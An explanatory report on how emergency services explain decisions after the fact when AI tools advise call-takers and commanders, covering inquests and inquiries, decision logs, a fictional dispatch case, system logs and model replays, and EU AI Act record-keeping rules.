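# Explaining emergency-service decisions after the fact when AI systems are part of the operation

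## Why emergency services must account for their decisions, and where AI enters them

Police officers, firefighters, ambulance crews and the call-takers who send them out often have to explain their decisions afterwards, whether at an inquest, in court, at a misconduct hearing or in a talk back at the station. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can ask questions and impose consequences. In this report, a "responder" is anyone in an emergency service who makes an operational decision, from the call-taker to the incident commander. A "reviewing body" is whoever examines that decision later.

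Artificial intelligence (AI) now supplies some of the information responders have when they make decisions, and drafts some of their written accounts of those decisions. An honest explanation of a decision therefore has to cover what the AI did as well as what the responder did, which is harder than it sounds.

Emergency decisions attract this scrutiny because the usual checks are missing when they are made. Nobody has time for a second opinion, and the facts come from a frightened caller or from smoke seen from the street. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) points out that when callers give ambiguous or thin information, dispatchers rely heavily on experience and can rank a case as more or less urgent than it is. A wrong ranking can lead to a death. Police decisions attract further scrutiny because officers can detain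 people and use force on them. The public also can't choose which service responds. A patient who dials 999 in Britain or 911 in the United States gets whichever ambulance service covers the address, and a bereaved family cannot switch to another, so asking questions afterwards is almost the only control they have.

### Who asks the questions

Seven kinds of body carry out most reviews of emergency-service decisions. The table describes how they operate in England and Wales; the United States has counterparts to most of them.

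| Reviewing body | What it asks | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Inquest (a coroner, sometimes with a jury) | Who died, when, where and how; in cases where the state may have failed to protect life, also in what circumstances | A formal conclusion about the death, and a report on preventing future deaths that the recipient must answer. It cannot decide civil liability or name anyone as criminally liable |
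| Statutory public inquiry | What happened, why, and what should change, within terms that a minister sets | Published findings and recommendations. It can compel witnesses and documents but cannot rule on liability |
| Conduct investigation | Whether an individual broke professional standards | A warning or dismissal, after a hearing; a paramedic can also lose professional registration |
| Inspectorate | How well the whole service works | Public grades and recommendations; the health and care regulator can also restrict or prosecute an ambulance provider |
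| Civil suit | Whether the service wronged this claimant and caused the harm | Damages |
| Legislature | Whether leaders acted properly, and whether law or funding should change | Public questioning, a critical report, new law, a different budget |
| Internal debrief | What the team would do differently next time | Retraining and new procedures, or referral to a conduct investigation |

Criminal courts stand behind all of these, though prosecutions of responders for operational decisions are rare.

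Several of these bodies can review the same decision and reach different conclusions. At Hillsborough Stadium in Sheffield on 15 April 1989, police opened an exit gate to relieve a crush outside, and supporters flowed into standing pens that were already full. The crush in the pens killed 97 Liverpool supporters. In 2016 an inquest jury returned a conclusion of unlawful killing, which required it to find gross negligence by the match commander, David Duckenfield. In 2019 a criminal jury acquitted him of gross negligence manslaughter. The two juries heard different evidence under different procedures.

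### Explanation, justification and blame

An explanation is a true account of what led to a decision. A justification is an argument that the decision was right, or at least reasonable. Blame is a judgement that somebody deserves reproach or punishment for it.

Suppose a caller says that a man has collapsed and is "snoring". The call-taker records him as breathing and sends an ambulance at a lower priority. He is actually in cardiac arrest, and the noise is agonal breathing, gasping that can continue for some minutes after the heart stops. The call-taker truthfully explains that she took the sound for ordinary breathing, but this doesn't justify her decision if standard training treats that sound in an unconscious patient as a warning sign. Whether she deserves blame is a separate question, because if her employer never gave her the training, most of the fault lies with the employer.

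Keeping these apart matters because they interfere with one another. A responder who expects blame has a reason to offer a justification when the reviewing body needs an explanation, or to give a false explanation. Hillsborough is the standard British example. On the day, Duckenfield told football officials that supporters had forced the gate, although he had ordered it opened. He admitted the lie at the second inquests in 2015. *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (Lawless, 2026) recounts that an independent inquiry had by then found that the police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the supporters.

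The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, commonly called the Hillsborough Law, is Parliament's response. Its main measure is a duty of candour, a legal obligation to tell the truth about a public tragedy regardless of the effect on an official's reputation. According to Liverpool FC's *Hillsborough Law legislation passed in House of Commons* (2026), the Bill creates a statutory "duty of candour and assistance" for public authorities and officials who deal with inquiries, inquests and similar investigations. It makes breach of that duty a criminal offence, adds an offence of misleading the public, and requires public authorities to have codes of conduct. Some similar duties already exist. NHS ambulance trusts have owed patients a statutory duty of candour since 2014, and police conduct rules have required officers to cooperate with investigations and inquiries since 2020. The Bill would put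 a general duty on public authorities, enforced by criminal law.

The Bill was probably not yet law at the end of October 2026. The House of Commons passed it unanimously on 14 July, after a delay over whether it would bind the intelligence services. It will bind them, with what Lawless describes as a "secure process" for disclosures that could affect national security. The Bill then went to the House of Lords, as Civil Service World's *Duty of candour* (2026) reported, and in July the Lords were expected to approve it within weeks. On 29 October an opinion article, PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026), still called it a Bill and criticised the quality of the scrutiny. It is uncertain whether the Bill received Royal Assent, the last step to becoming law, between then and early December, so it is safer to treat the new duty as pending.

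The final Act could have a large practical effect on the use of AI even if it never mentions AI. A police force that knew an AI tool had contributed to a decision, but didn't disclose this at an inquest, would struggle to show that it had been candid.

### Reasonable on what they knew

An explanation can be truthful without justifying the decision. To judge the justification, reviewing bodies usually ask, in some form, whether the decision was reasonable given what the responder knew, or should have known, at the time. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989) the US Supreme Court told courts to judge police use of force from the standpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998) the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can breach the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to a particular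 person and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers.

A review may consider what a decision-maker should have known as well as what they knew. During the Grenfell Tower fire in London in 2017, which killed 72 people, control-room staff kept telling residents to stay in their flats until after 02:30. In its first report, in 2019, the public inquiry concluded that commanders could and should have decided to evacuate between 01:30 and 01:50. It also criticised the failure to pass information from callers reliably from the control room to the commanders at the tower. When a service has information that its decision-maker lacks, a reviewing body will want to know why.

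The test also depends on the type of proceeding. In English criminal law, a person who uses force in self-defence is judged on the facts as they honestly believed them to be, even if they were mistaken. In a civil claim, the mistaken belief must also be reasonable. An officer who uses force because of a false computer alert might therefore have a defence in a criminal court but lose the civil case if a reasonable officer would have doubted the alert.

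The AI's output is therefore part of the evidence, and a reviewing body that hears only the recording of a call will miss it. Suppose software had also been monitoring the call about the snoring man. If it displayed a warning of possible cardiac arrest and the call-taker kept the lower priority, the warning was part of what she knew, and she has to explain why she set it aside. If the warning appeared in a window she had no reason to look at, the dispute is about what she should have known and the responsibility of whoever designed the screen. If the software displayed nothing, the lack of a warning may have reassured her.

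It will also need to know how reliable the tool was. Ignoring an alert is hard to defend if the tool's alerts are nearly always right, but may be good practice if nine in ten are wrong. Published research offers limited help here. Lee and colleagues searched six databases for journal articles on AI in emergency medical call-taking and dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026, and found 18 that met their criteria. Eleven developed a model on past data and tested it internally. None of those eleven tested the model on independent data, such as data from another region, or checked its calibration, meaning whether events that the model rates at 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Only two of the 18 were randomised trials. Neither showed consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes, and the reviewers rated one at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the other.

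The review excluded conference papers and preprints, and companies may hold unpublished test results. Still, a coroner who asks how often a tool is right in a particular control room, with its own callers, cannot count on finding the answer in a journal.

### Four points of entry

AI reaches emergency decisions at four main points, and each leaves a reviewing body with a different problem.

AI enters these decisions most directly through prompts during an emergency call. Software follows the conversation, or a live transcript of it, and suggests a question, a diagnosis or a priority while the call-taker is still talking. In this arrangement, known as decision support, the system advises and a person keeps the formal power to decide. Researchers have most often studied how to recognise the patient's condition, the subject of 11 of the 18 papers that Lee and colleagues reviewed. Three of those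 11 described attempts to detect cardiac arrest during the call. The Seattle Fire Department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without public disclosure, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). In June 2026 APCO International, an association for people who work in emergency communications, announced a partnership to put its call protocols into CommsCoach ASSIST, a product of the company GovWorx. APCO's page *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* also describes a working group that is writing a standard on how centres should adopt AI.

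In New Orleans, the AI system goes beyond advice and deals with callers directly, but only when every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. If the caller is calling about the same crash, the system gives information or an update. It passes any other call to a person. The city's 911 agency has used the system for about two years, its director said in TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). If the system ever mistook a second crash for the one already reported, there might be no call-taker's decision to examine on that call. The decision that mattered would be the agency's choice of the 200-metre limit and the other conditions.

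Sensors and cameras raise alerts before any responder is thinking about the case. A facial recognition system matches a passer-by to a watchlist, or a microphone network sends a gunshot alert, and an officer goes to look. The officer's reasons for going are then largely the system's output. Events are harder to reconstruct when a system misses something. If it fails to flag a wanted man, nobody decides whether to act, and there may be no record that there was a decision to make.

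AI reaches commanders through information gathering. Before a large event, or during a long incident, someone has to search old reports, intelligence and the open web, and summarise the results on a page. A general-purpose AI assistant does this quickly but can also make things up. An invented item may look exactly like a real one on the page the commander receives, with nothing to show which software or search it came from. West Midlands Police, in England, had to account for a decision that drew on AI errors.

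Report drafting comes after the decision. Software turns body-camera audio or dictated notes into a draft, which the responder corrects and signs. Although the software cannot have influenced what the responder did, it can influence what everyone later believes happened, because the incident report is often the first thing a reviewing body reads, alongside any decision log (the responder's own record of the choice and the reasons for it).

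### How widespread this is

The newest figures come from the United States, where Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on 3 December that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure comes from the *State of AI in Public Safety* survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, a group that largely excludes patrol officers, fire crews and paramedics. The 42% is also imprecise, because it can include both a centre where software listens to every call and one that is still considering a purchase.

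A day later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) reported a much higher number. It attributed the research to APCO International and RapidSOS, a company that sells technology to 911 centres. Both articles name the same three priorities, so they very likely describe the same survey, and the gap presumably depends on what counts as "exploring". Neither headline number is the share of centres using AI on live calls.

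In an earlier survey of 1,379 emergency communications staff, centres reported growing use of AI for transcription, translation and triage, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* (2025). Respondents to the December 2026 survey said AI should start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers.

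Machine translation of emergency calls is routine work, but the translation can be important evidence of why a call-taker made a decision. When the call-taker and caller share no language, the call-taker knows what the caller said only through the translation. If the system translates "he can't breathe" as "he can't sleep", a slow response may have been reasonable given that translation, and only the original audio will show the error.

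For responders outside the control room, the best available numbers come from a survey summarised in Security Today's *AI Security Device* (2026). In it, 51% of first responders reported using AI to automate administrative tasks, 49% to support real-time video surveillance and facial recognition, and 46% to summarise reports. The survey comes from a technology vendor, which has an interest in high numbers, so the figures are better read as a sign of where AI use is heading than as an exact count. In the same survey, 69% of first responders said they rely on outside technology partners for their AI tools, so a coroner who wants to know what an AI tool displayed may have to ask a company as well as the ambulance service.

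## What responders write down when they decide

A decision log is useful to a reviewing body mainly because the responder wrote down the decision, the information behind it and the reasons before anyone had begun to argue about what went wrong. Lawyers may examine it years later. At the Nottingham Inquiry (2026), which concerns the killing of three people in the city in June 2023, counsel questioned a witness in March 2026 about a single entry, decision 91. It dealt with press inquiries about an earlier assault on an emergency worker, and with a court warrant that nobody had executed.

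Call-takers type notes into the dispatch record during the call, and constables write in pocket notebooks. Formal logs are mainly for commanders. In England and Wales, police commanders work to guidance from the College of Policing, the profession's standards body. Under its *Record keeping* (2026), first published on 2 September, each level of command keeps its own log of what it sees, hears, says and decides, with the reasons. The log must cover inactivity as well as activity, so a commander who considers sending officers in but holds them back must record that decision.

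### The boxes on the form

The main British template is *The Joint Decision Model (JDM)* from JESIP, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles, which give police, fire and ambulance services a common way of working at a shared incident. The model has five stages, arranged around the aim of saving lives and reducing harm. Commanders gather information, assess the risks and form a working strategy, consider their powers and policies, identify options, then act and review the result. They repeat the stages as the incident changes.

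JESIP's *Joint Decision Log* (2016), an example form, follows much the same order. For each decision the commander fills in six boxes:

1. **Situation:** what has happened, what the commander knows so far and what might happen next.
2. **Threats and risks:** whether to act at once or look for more information, and what could go wrong.
3. **Policies and procedures:** the ones the commander took into account.
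4. **Options:** the courses of action open, given the urgency and the limits of the information.
5. **Decision and rationale:** why the commander is doing this, what should happen as a result, and whether the benefit is in proportion to the risk.
6. **Review:** when the commander looked at the decision again, and with what result.

The form also has spaces for the time of the decision, the names of the people who made it and the name of the person who wrote it down. At a large incident, the commander often makes the decisions while a "loggist" records them.

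JESIP's *Joint Decision Logging* (2022) requires commanders to make each log entry at the first reasonable opportunity and to explain any delay of more than a few minutes. They must cross out mistakes with a single line and initial them, so that a later reader can still see the mistake. They must also rule through blank space so that nobody can add text there afterwards.

Under the Incident Command System, the standard way of organising an emergency response in the United States, staff can keep an activity log on a common form called ICS 214. The form has spaces for the person's name, position, agency and assigned resources, and a running list of times and "notable activities". Anyone from a single crew upwards can keep one. It has no box for options or reasons, though responders can add them. A reviewing body would probably get a decent timeline from these forms, but would have to ask the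 responders why they acted as they did.

### What went wrong with the records in Manchester

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people as a concert ended at Manchester Arena. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) examined the emergency response and the records that responders had made of it. The fire service expected officers to log decisions as they made them or, if they couldn't, within 24 hours. The ambulance service allowed 72 hours, which the inquiry's chairman, Sir John Saunders, considered too long for accuracy.

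Responders wrote inaccurate notes of some important telephone calls, and the errors came to light only because the calls had been recorded. Saunders wrote that inaccurate notes "can be worse than no notes", because readers presume that they are right. Senior fire officers also held many of their conversations by mobile phone, and later disagreed about what they had said. Saunders had to settle those disputes, where he could, before he could work out what needed to improve.

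Recordings filled some of the gaps in the written record. Inspector Dale Sexton, the force duty officer, was in initial command for Greater Manchester Police, and the inquiry found that he soon had too many tasks to handle (Police Professional, *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'*, 2022). A commander that busy has no time to write everything down. But Sexton had a Dictaphone running, and Saunders counted the recording among the most important evidence he received. It let him judge how busy and stressed the people on it were.

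The evidence did not always show why commanders made their decisions. Sexton's first witness statement is dated 6 December 2019, two and a half years after the attack. The criminal investigation had, for good reason, focused on the bombing rather than command decisions, so nobody asked many of the commanders for a statement until preparations for the inquests began.

The force's leaders were also badly informed. Sexton had declared Operation Plato, the emergency services' plan for a marauding terrorist attack, but had not told the other services. In March 2018 the chief constable wrote to an earlier review that those services had been "informed of the Plato declaration". The force corrected the letter on the next working day. Saunders was more worried that its leaders still hadn't grasped such a basic fact more than nine months after the attack.

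Practice has changed since. North West Ambulance Service has cut its deadline to 24 hours, given every incident commander a Dictaphone and begun training commanders to keep logs. Greater Manchester's fire service is issuing 233 body-worn cameras across 41 stations, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service deploys body worn cameras*. Police Professional's *Emergency response guidance overhauled after lessons from major disasters* (2026) explains that the College of Policing's new guidance also followed lessons from Manchester, Hillsborough and Grenfell. Cameras and Dictaphones will record more of what commanders say and hear, but commanders will still have to give the reasons for their decisions.

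### Recognising a situation and acting

Even a prompt and careful log can mislead, because the form's options box is designed for commanders who compare several options. Experienced commanders seldom decide this way and often have only one option in mind.

The classic evidence comes from *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), a study for the US Army, which wanted to know how people decide under pressure. The researchers interviewed urban fire commanders about their hardest cases. Klein recalls, in an account published by the USDA Forest Service, that these commanders had about 20 years' experience. The researchers found signs that the commander had compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of the 156 decision points covered. In more than 80%, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and chose the action that usually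 goes with it.

In the recognition-primed decision model, described by Klein and his colleagues, the commander imagines carrying out the first plausible action and orders it if it seems likely to work. The commander considers a second option only if the first does not.

The study relied on interviews after the event, which is a weakness because commanders may have forgotten options they had briefly weighed. However, these incidents were difficult and unusual, so one would expect more deliberation than normal. Later research has produced similar findings. Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026) conclude from it, in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, that responders rarely compare alternatives systematically, although much command doctrine and many decision-support tools assume that they do.

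Suppose a fire commander sees smoke pushing out of an upstairs window and sends a crew in through the front door. An hour later she fills in the options box on the form: "Considered entry from rear. Rejected, poor access." She may not have thought of the rear entrance when she made the decision. She could have added it later, with no intent to deceive, because the form has a box for options and this was a sensible one. If so, she has written a justification instead of an explanation, and an inquest could spend a morning testing reasoning that never took place.

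An honest entry would be shorter. It would record what she saw, what kind of fire she thought it was, what she expected to happen and, if it is true, that she considered nothing else. That can be more useful to a reviewing body than a list of rejected options. In 2013 firefighters in West, Texas, attacked a fire at a fertiliser depot, and the ammonium nitrate stored there exploded and killed several of them. Kern and colleagues argue that the visible signs pointed to a structure fire, and the established routine for those was to go in and fight them. If that is right, the lesson is that crews need to be able to recognise a dangerous fire that looks ordinary.

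The options box can be accurate, because training can change how commanders decide. Sabrina Cohen-Hatton, a fire officer and researcher, developed a quick mental checklist called "decision controls". The Hippocratic Post reported that it moved commanders away from intuition and towards analysis in virtual-reality simulations and live burns. JESIP's form includes decision controls in its rationale box. Commanders can truthfully write down the answers only if they ran through the checklist before giving the order.

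### What to add when AI has advised

Neither JESIP's log form nor the College of Policing's page on record keeping mentions AI, but older rules arguably cover it. The joint operating principles in force at the time of the Manchester attack required decision-makers to record their "information sources" as well as their rationale, and an on-screen prompt from an AI system is an information source.

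When AI advised on a decision, the entry also needs to record the output exactly as it appeared on screen, the time it appeared, whether the responder followed it, followed part of it or overrode it, and why. A paraphrase such as "system said low priority" doesn't show whether the responder saw a firm instruction, a tentative suggestion or a bare number. Following the advice needs a reason just as much as overriding it does.

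Responders can only record the reasons the system gives them. *Supporting Responsible Human-AI Cooperation for Emergency Responders* (Mioch, 2025) describes work on an AI decision aid for Dutch fire services, including nine group sessions with 36 staff, nearly all of them incident commanders or dispatchers. Overreliance on the AI was one of the effects identified. One of Mioch's design requirements is that the system can explain why it gave a particular piece of advice, in a form suited to the user's job. If a tool can't do this, a dispatcher may have only a score to record.

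A fictional call, to which later sections return, shows the difference that a good entry can make. At 02:12 a woman rings about her husband, who is 58. He has had pain high in his stomach since supper, has vomited twice and is sweating. He is awake and talking, and has no chest pain. At 02:14:10 a prompt appears on the dispatcher's screen: "Consider nurse line. Score 0.81." The nurse line is a telephone service for patients who don't seem to need an ambulance. The score is the model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the call suits that service, and the software displays the prompt whenever the score reaches a threshold of 0.75. The screen shows neither the threshold nor any reasons. At 02:14:32 the dispatcher accepts the suggestion, and the call goes to the nurse line. Three hours later the man's wife finds him dead. (What the nurse did would need its own investigation, and the example leaves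 it aside.)

A poor entry in the dispatch record might read:

> 02:14. Man, 58, stomach pain and vomiting. Alert, no chest pain. Not an emergency. Referred to nurse line in line with procedure.

A good one might read:

> I wrote this at 02:19 because another call came in first. The patient is a man of 58. His wife reported that he had had pain high in the stomach since supper, had vomited twice and was sweating. He was awake and talking, with no chest pain. I took it for a stomach upset and was about to send an ambulance at routine priority. At 02:14:10 the screen showed "Consider nurse line. Score 0.81", with no reasons. I accepted at 02:14:32 because it fitted what I already thought and these prompts are usually right. I asked nothing further after the prompt and did not consider a higher priority. Dispatcher, desk 4

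The poor entry leaves out the sweating and the prompt, though it contains no outright lie, and its stated reason would fit any referral. A coroner reading it would assume that the dispatcher decided unaided. The good entry is much less comfortable for its author because it records that an ambulance was about to go, that the prompt changed the plan, and that no further questions followed. The coroner can also check its claim that the prompts are "usually right".

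The dispatcher could still be mistaken about how much the prompt mattered, since memory and hindsight distort such accounts. The dispatcher also can't record details they never saw, such as the 0.75 threshold and the model version. Those will appear, if anywhere, in the automatic system log.

### Whether the effort is worth it

No control room could write an entry like the good one for every call. It is about 90 words long, which takes more than two minutes to type at 40 words a minute, and another caller may be waiting during the typing. The decision itself took 22 seconds.

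London's fire service faced the same problem after Grenfell, where nobody started a decision log for a considerable time and the officer who eventually kept it had no training as a loggist. London Fire Brigade's *Improving the Recording of Decisions* (2021) matches the type of record to the incident. At most incidents, ordinary radio messages are enough. A commander who makes one or two key decisions, such as departing from standard procedure to attempt a rescue, fills in a short form. Only major or especially sensitive incidents need a loggist and a full log, and the brigade expected fewer than ten of those a year. Six pilot courses trained 76 loggists for £7,200. The brigade decided against training every operational officer because it would have cost around £500,000.

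Besides the expense, the brigade recognised that writing under pressure could be hard for staff with dyslexia, and it was looking at dictation as an alternative. It also planned to use body-worn video to cover the period before a loggist arrives, but would delete the footage after 28 days unless somebody had asked to keep it. Inquests can take years to reach a decision, and records have to be kept until then. West Midlands Police was put in an awkward position because notes had been destroyed.

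The benefits of logging mostly come later and go to other people. Saunders found that the missing recordings in Manchester had not affected the response, though they may have made it harder to learn from. The London brigade did see a benefit for commanders, who would have a clear record of the circumstances they had faced if someone later challenged them, but that may seem remote to a dispatcher in the middle of a night shift.

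With AI advice, the sensible compromise is for the software to store the prompt, the score, the times and the click, and for the dispatcher to record only the reason. A service could limit even that to high-risk calls, such as those where accepting the advice means that no ambulance goes. Requiring reasons only for overrides would be a mistake, because accepting the advice would then take one click, while rejecting it would take a click and a typed sentence. That would give a tired dispatcher a small extra incentive to accept the advice on every call.

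## Recovering what the AI system showed and did

To find out what the software did behind the dispatcher's screen in the fictional call, an investigator needs the system log, the machine's automatic record of its inputs, outputs, settings and version. A good log of the call might contain these lines:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:12:04 | Call connects to desk 4. Speech model 2.8 starts a live transcript |
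| 02:14:09 | Advice model 4.2 scores the transcript so far. Score 0.8137 |
| 02:14:10 | Score exceeds threshold of 0.75. Screen displays "Consider nurse line. Score 0.81" |
| 02:14:32 | Desk 4 clicks "accept" |
| 02:14:35 | System transfers call to nurse line |

The service also has to keep the material behind those lines, starting with the input as the model received it. In this example the advice model worked from the transcript as it stood at 02:14:09, not from the caller's voice. If the speech software had turned "he's sweating" into "he's waiting", the model could not have taken the symptom into account. An investigator with only the audio would hear the symptom and wonder why the advice did not reflect it.

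What the system produced and what the screen displayed need separate records, because software can produce a warning that nobody sees. A stored score of 0.8137 doesn't show how the on-screen prompt was worded, how large it was or whether another window covered it. A screenshot would show most of this. Without one, the investigator needs the screen design that was in use at the time.

The dispatch system and the AI tool may run on different clocks, so their combined records can show events in the wrong order. Suppose the dispatch system records the dispatcher's click and the supplier's server records the prompt. If the server's clock is 30 seconds fast, it records the prompt at 02:14:40, eight seconds after the click, and the dispatcher seems to have decided before the advice arrived.

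The version, settings and threshold matter most when somebody has changed them. Suppose the settings history shows that the service lowered the threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 nine days before the call, to reduce demand on its ambulances. At the old setting, a score of 0.81 would have produced no prompt, and the dispatcher says they were about to send an ambulance. The inquest would then have a management decision to examine, which the record of the call alone would not show. The history should also include changes made after the death, because anyone who tests the system later will be testing the changed one.

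### Running the call again

Computer records can be wrong. British courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters in cases that relied on the Post Office's faulty accounting software. Investigators therefore have good reason to test a log before trusting it. The best test is a replay, which means running the same input through the same system again.

Omeiza and Kunze, in *2.8 Explainability*, cite a similar recommendation for driverless cars. Britain's National Physical Laboratory recommended that investigators be able to interrogate autonomous decision-making systems after an incident, and that key data from before, during and after an accident be stored.

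For the fictional call, a replay would go roughly like this:

1. Make a sealed copy of the log, audio, transcript and settings before anyone experiments with them.
2. Restore advice model 4.2, with the settings of that night, on a computer that has no connection to live calls.
3. Feed in the transcript exactly as it stood at 02:14:09. The full transcript of the call would include words that the model didn't have when it gave its advice.
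4. Compare the new score with 0.8137, and check that the software displays the same prompt.
5. Repeat the exercise with a few dozen other calls from the same week.

A matching score is good evidence that the log is accurate and that version 4.2 responds to this transcript as recorded. A score of 0.62 would not prove that anybody had tampered with the log. If the scores for the other calls are wrong too, the investigator has probably restored the system incorrectly. If only the fatal call's score differs, that call's stored input is the first thing to check.

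A replay that starts from the transcript tests only the advice model. To test the whole chain, the investigator must also restore speech model 2.8 and start from the audio.

### Why a replay may be impossible

The old model is often no longer available. Suppliers routinely retrain their models, and a death gives them a strong reason to do so. Suppose the supplier has moved to version 4.3, which scores the same transcript at 0.62 and displays no prompt. A coroner who watched a demonstration of version 4.3 might conclude that the tool handles such calls well, which is true of that version, but the dispatcher was using version 4.2.

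The problem is worse if the tool runs on a general-purpose model that the supplier rents from an AI company, because these companies withdraw old models and the supplier may never have had a copy.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, because they usually choose each word partly at random from a list of likely candidates. Turning the randomness off doesn't always prevent this, since servers process many users' requests together and tiny rounding differences can change which word is chosen. An investigator can still run the prompt many times and count how often the logged answer appears. An answer with a 1% chance of appearing would turn up at least once in 300 runs about 95% of the time, so if the logged answer never appears in 300 runs, the investigator should suspect that the replay or the log is wrong. If it appears in 40 of them, the replay shows only that the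 system could have given that answer, and the stored output is still the only proof that it did.

Live data makes the input to any kind of model hard to recover. A dispatch tool might use the number of free ambulances, their locations and the current traffic. Those values change by the minute, and the system that supplies them may keep only the latest. If so, investigators can recover the input only if the AI tool stored its own copy at the time.

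With an AI assistant, the missing input may be the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. The user types only part of it. The rest can include the supplier's hidden instructions, earlier messages and documents the software looked up. Staff may clear the conversation, or the company may delete it after a set period to protect privacy. Some report-writing tools also discard their drafts. Without the prompt, an investigator can't tell whether a false statement originated with the model or was already in the text it received.

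Finally, some of the records may belong to other organisations. The ambulance service might hold the record of what staff clicked, the software supplier the score, and an AI company the model. A coroner in England and Wales can require people to produce documents, but that power is hard to use against a company abroad and cannot recover a deleted file. The service has the most leverage before it buys the system. Its contract can require the supplier to give it a copy of every log, keep old versions for a minimum period, and freeze all relevant records as soon as the service reports a serious incident.

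### A flight recorder for robots

Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators don't have to depend on whatever evidence survives a crash. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, called an "ethical black box". UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* describes it as a standard device that every robot, and some AI systems, would be legally required to carry. The device would continuously log the system's internal state, key decisions and samples of its sensor data, all timestamped.

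Their project, RoboTIPS, built several of these recorders, including one for a small robot called the e-puck, and had drafted an open standard by 2022, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an ethical black box* (2022). It also staged mock accidents to test whether the recorders help investigators. RoboTIPS reported that the investigators in a pilot correctly worked out the robot's role.

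The team learned more from a later trial, because part of the recorder failed. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged in February 2024 with a powered suit that helps its wearer lift things. Volunteers played a warehouse worker, his colleagues, a paramedic and the manufacturer's expert. In the story, the worker scuffles with his supervisor, who falls and hurts his back. The worker then carries on alone, against advice, and is later found unconscious after a box hit him in the face. Two investigators, who knew only what type of robot was involved, interviewed everyone and then examined the log.

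The recorder was meant to store 12 readings a second. Six covered the wearer's muscle signals and the resulting commands to the suit, and six covered the position, torque and temperature of the suit's elbows. A fault that day lost the muscle-sensor data. The log recorded no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that the worker might not have pushed his supervisor, but the investigators couldn't be confident without the muscle data.

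They did much better with the second accident. All the readings had dropped to zero at the time of the fall, so they correctly concluded that the suit had lost power. The organisers had deliberately disconnected it.

The paper calls the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss. That seems too strong, since the team recognised in the debrief that a broken recorder could also produce a log full of zeros. They proposed adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working.

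Emergency control rooms should adopt this idea by having their AI software log its status every few seconds. If software that listens for cardiac arrest displays nothing during a call, it may have detected no cardiac arrest or it may have crashed. Regular entries such as "running, latest score 0.31, no alert" would let an investigator distinguish the two. Without them, a serious failure such as a crash could leave little evidence.

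The investigators also found the data hard to read and asked for a tool that could plot or animate it. They would have preferred to study the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions. But Winfield and colleagues report that the investigators also worried about starting with the log, because logs are persuasive and record only part of what happened. An investigator who has already seen "accept" at 02:14:32 may not ask the dispatcher what else was happening at the desk.

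This evidence is modest because it comes from the people who invented the recorder, and no second pair of investigators examined the same accident without the log, so the trial can't show how much difference the recorder made. But it shows that investigators can reach a correct conclusion from a partial log, and that a missing sensor can leave a basic question unanswered.

Winfield also led the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE. The standard treats incident investigators as a group with different needs from users or the public. For each group it sets levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5, worded so that an assessor can test whether a system meets them. The levels for investigators are mainly about recording what the system did, and higher levels require more. IEEE 7001 doesn't specify which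 level a dispatch tool should reach, so a fire or ambulance service could choose one and write it into the purchase contract, which would be clearer than asking a supplier for "full audit logs".

### What European law will require

The European Union will require logging for many of these tools. Its AI Act classes systems as "high-risk" if they evaluate or classify emergency calls, dispatch responders or set dispatch priorities. Services may still use these systems, but suppliers and users must meet extra requirements, including some on record-keeping.

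A tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives the example of software that listens to a call, compares it with past calls and helps the call-taker judge its severity. The tool in the fictional call would almost certainly be high-risk too. A tool that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords falls outside the high-risk category. So does general disaster forecasting, unless the system is specifically intended to decide when or where responders go. A commander's display that gathers casualty locations and sensor readings falls within the category but is exempt, because it organises facts without ranking patients.

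If a service bought its transcription software as a separate product, the law could require logs from the advice model but not from the transcription software. Investigators might then struggle to tell whether a misheard word explains the advice. The European Commission may still change this distinction. According to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, it was taking comments on the draft until 23 July 2026.

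Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. For remote biometric identification, such as police facial recognition, the article lists what the log must contain as a minimum:

- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Emergency-call systems have no such list. Their logs must record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the product after its sale and in use. A supplier could arguably meet those aims without storing the wording on the dispatcher's screen or the threshold in force at the time, although the people running an inquest would want both.

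The minimum retention period is also short. Article 19 of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, applies to "providers", the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. It requires them to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for "deployers", the organisations that use the system.

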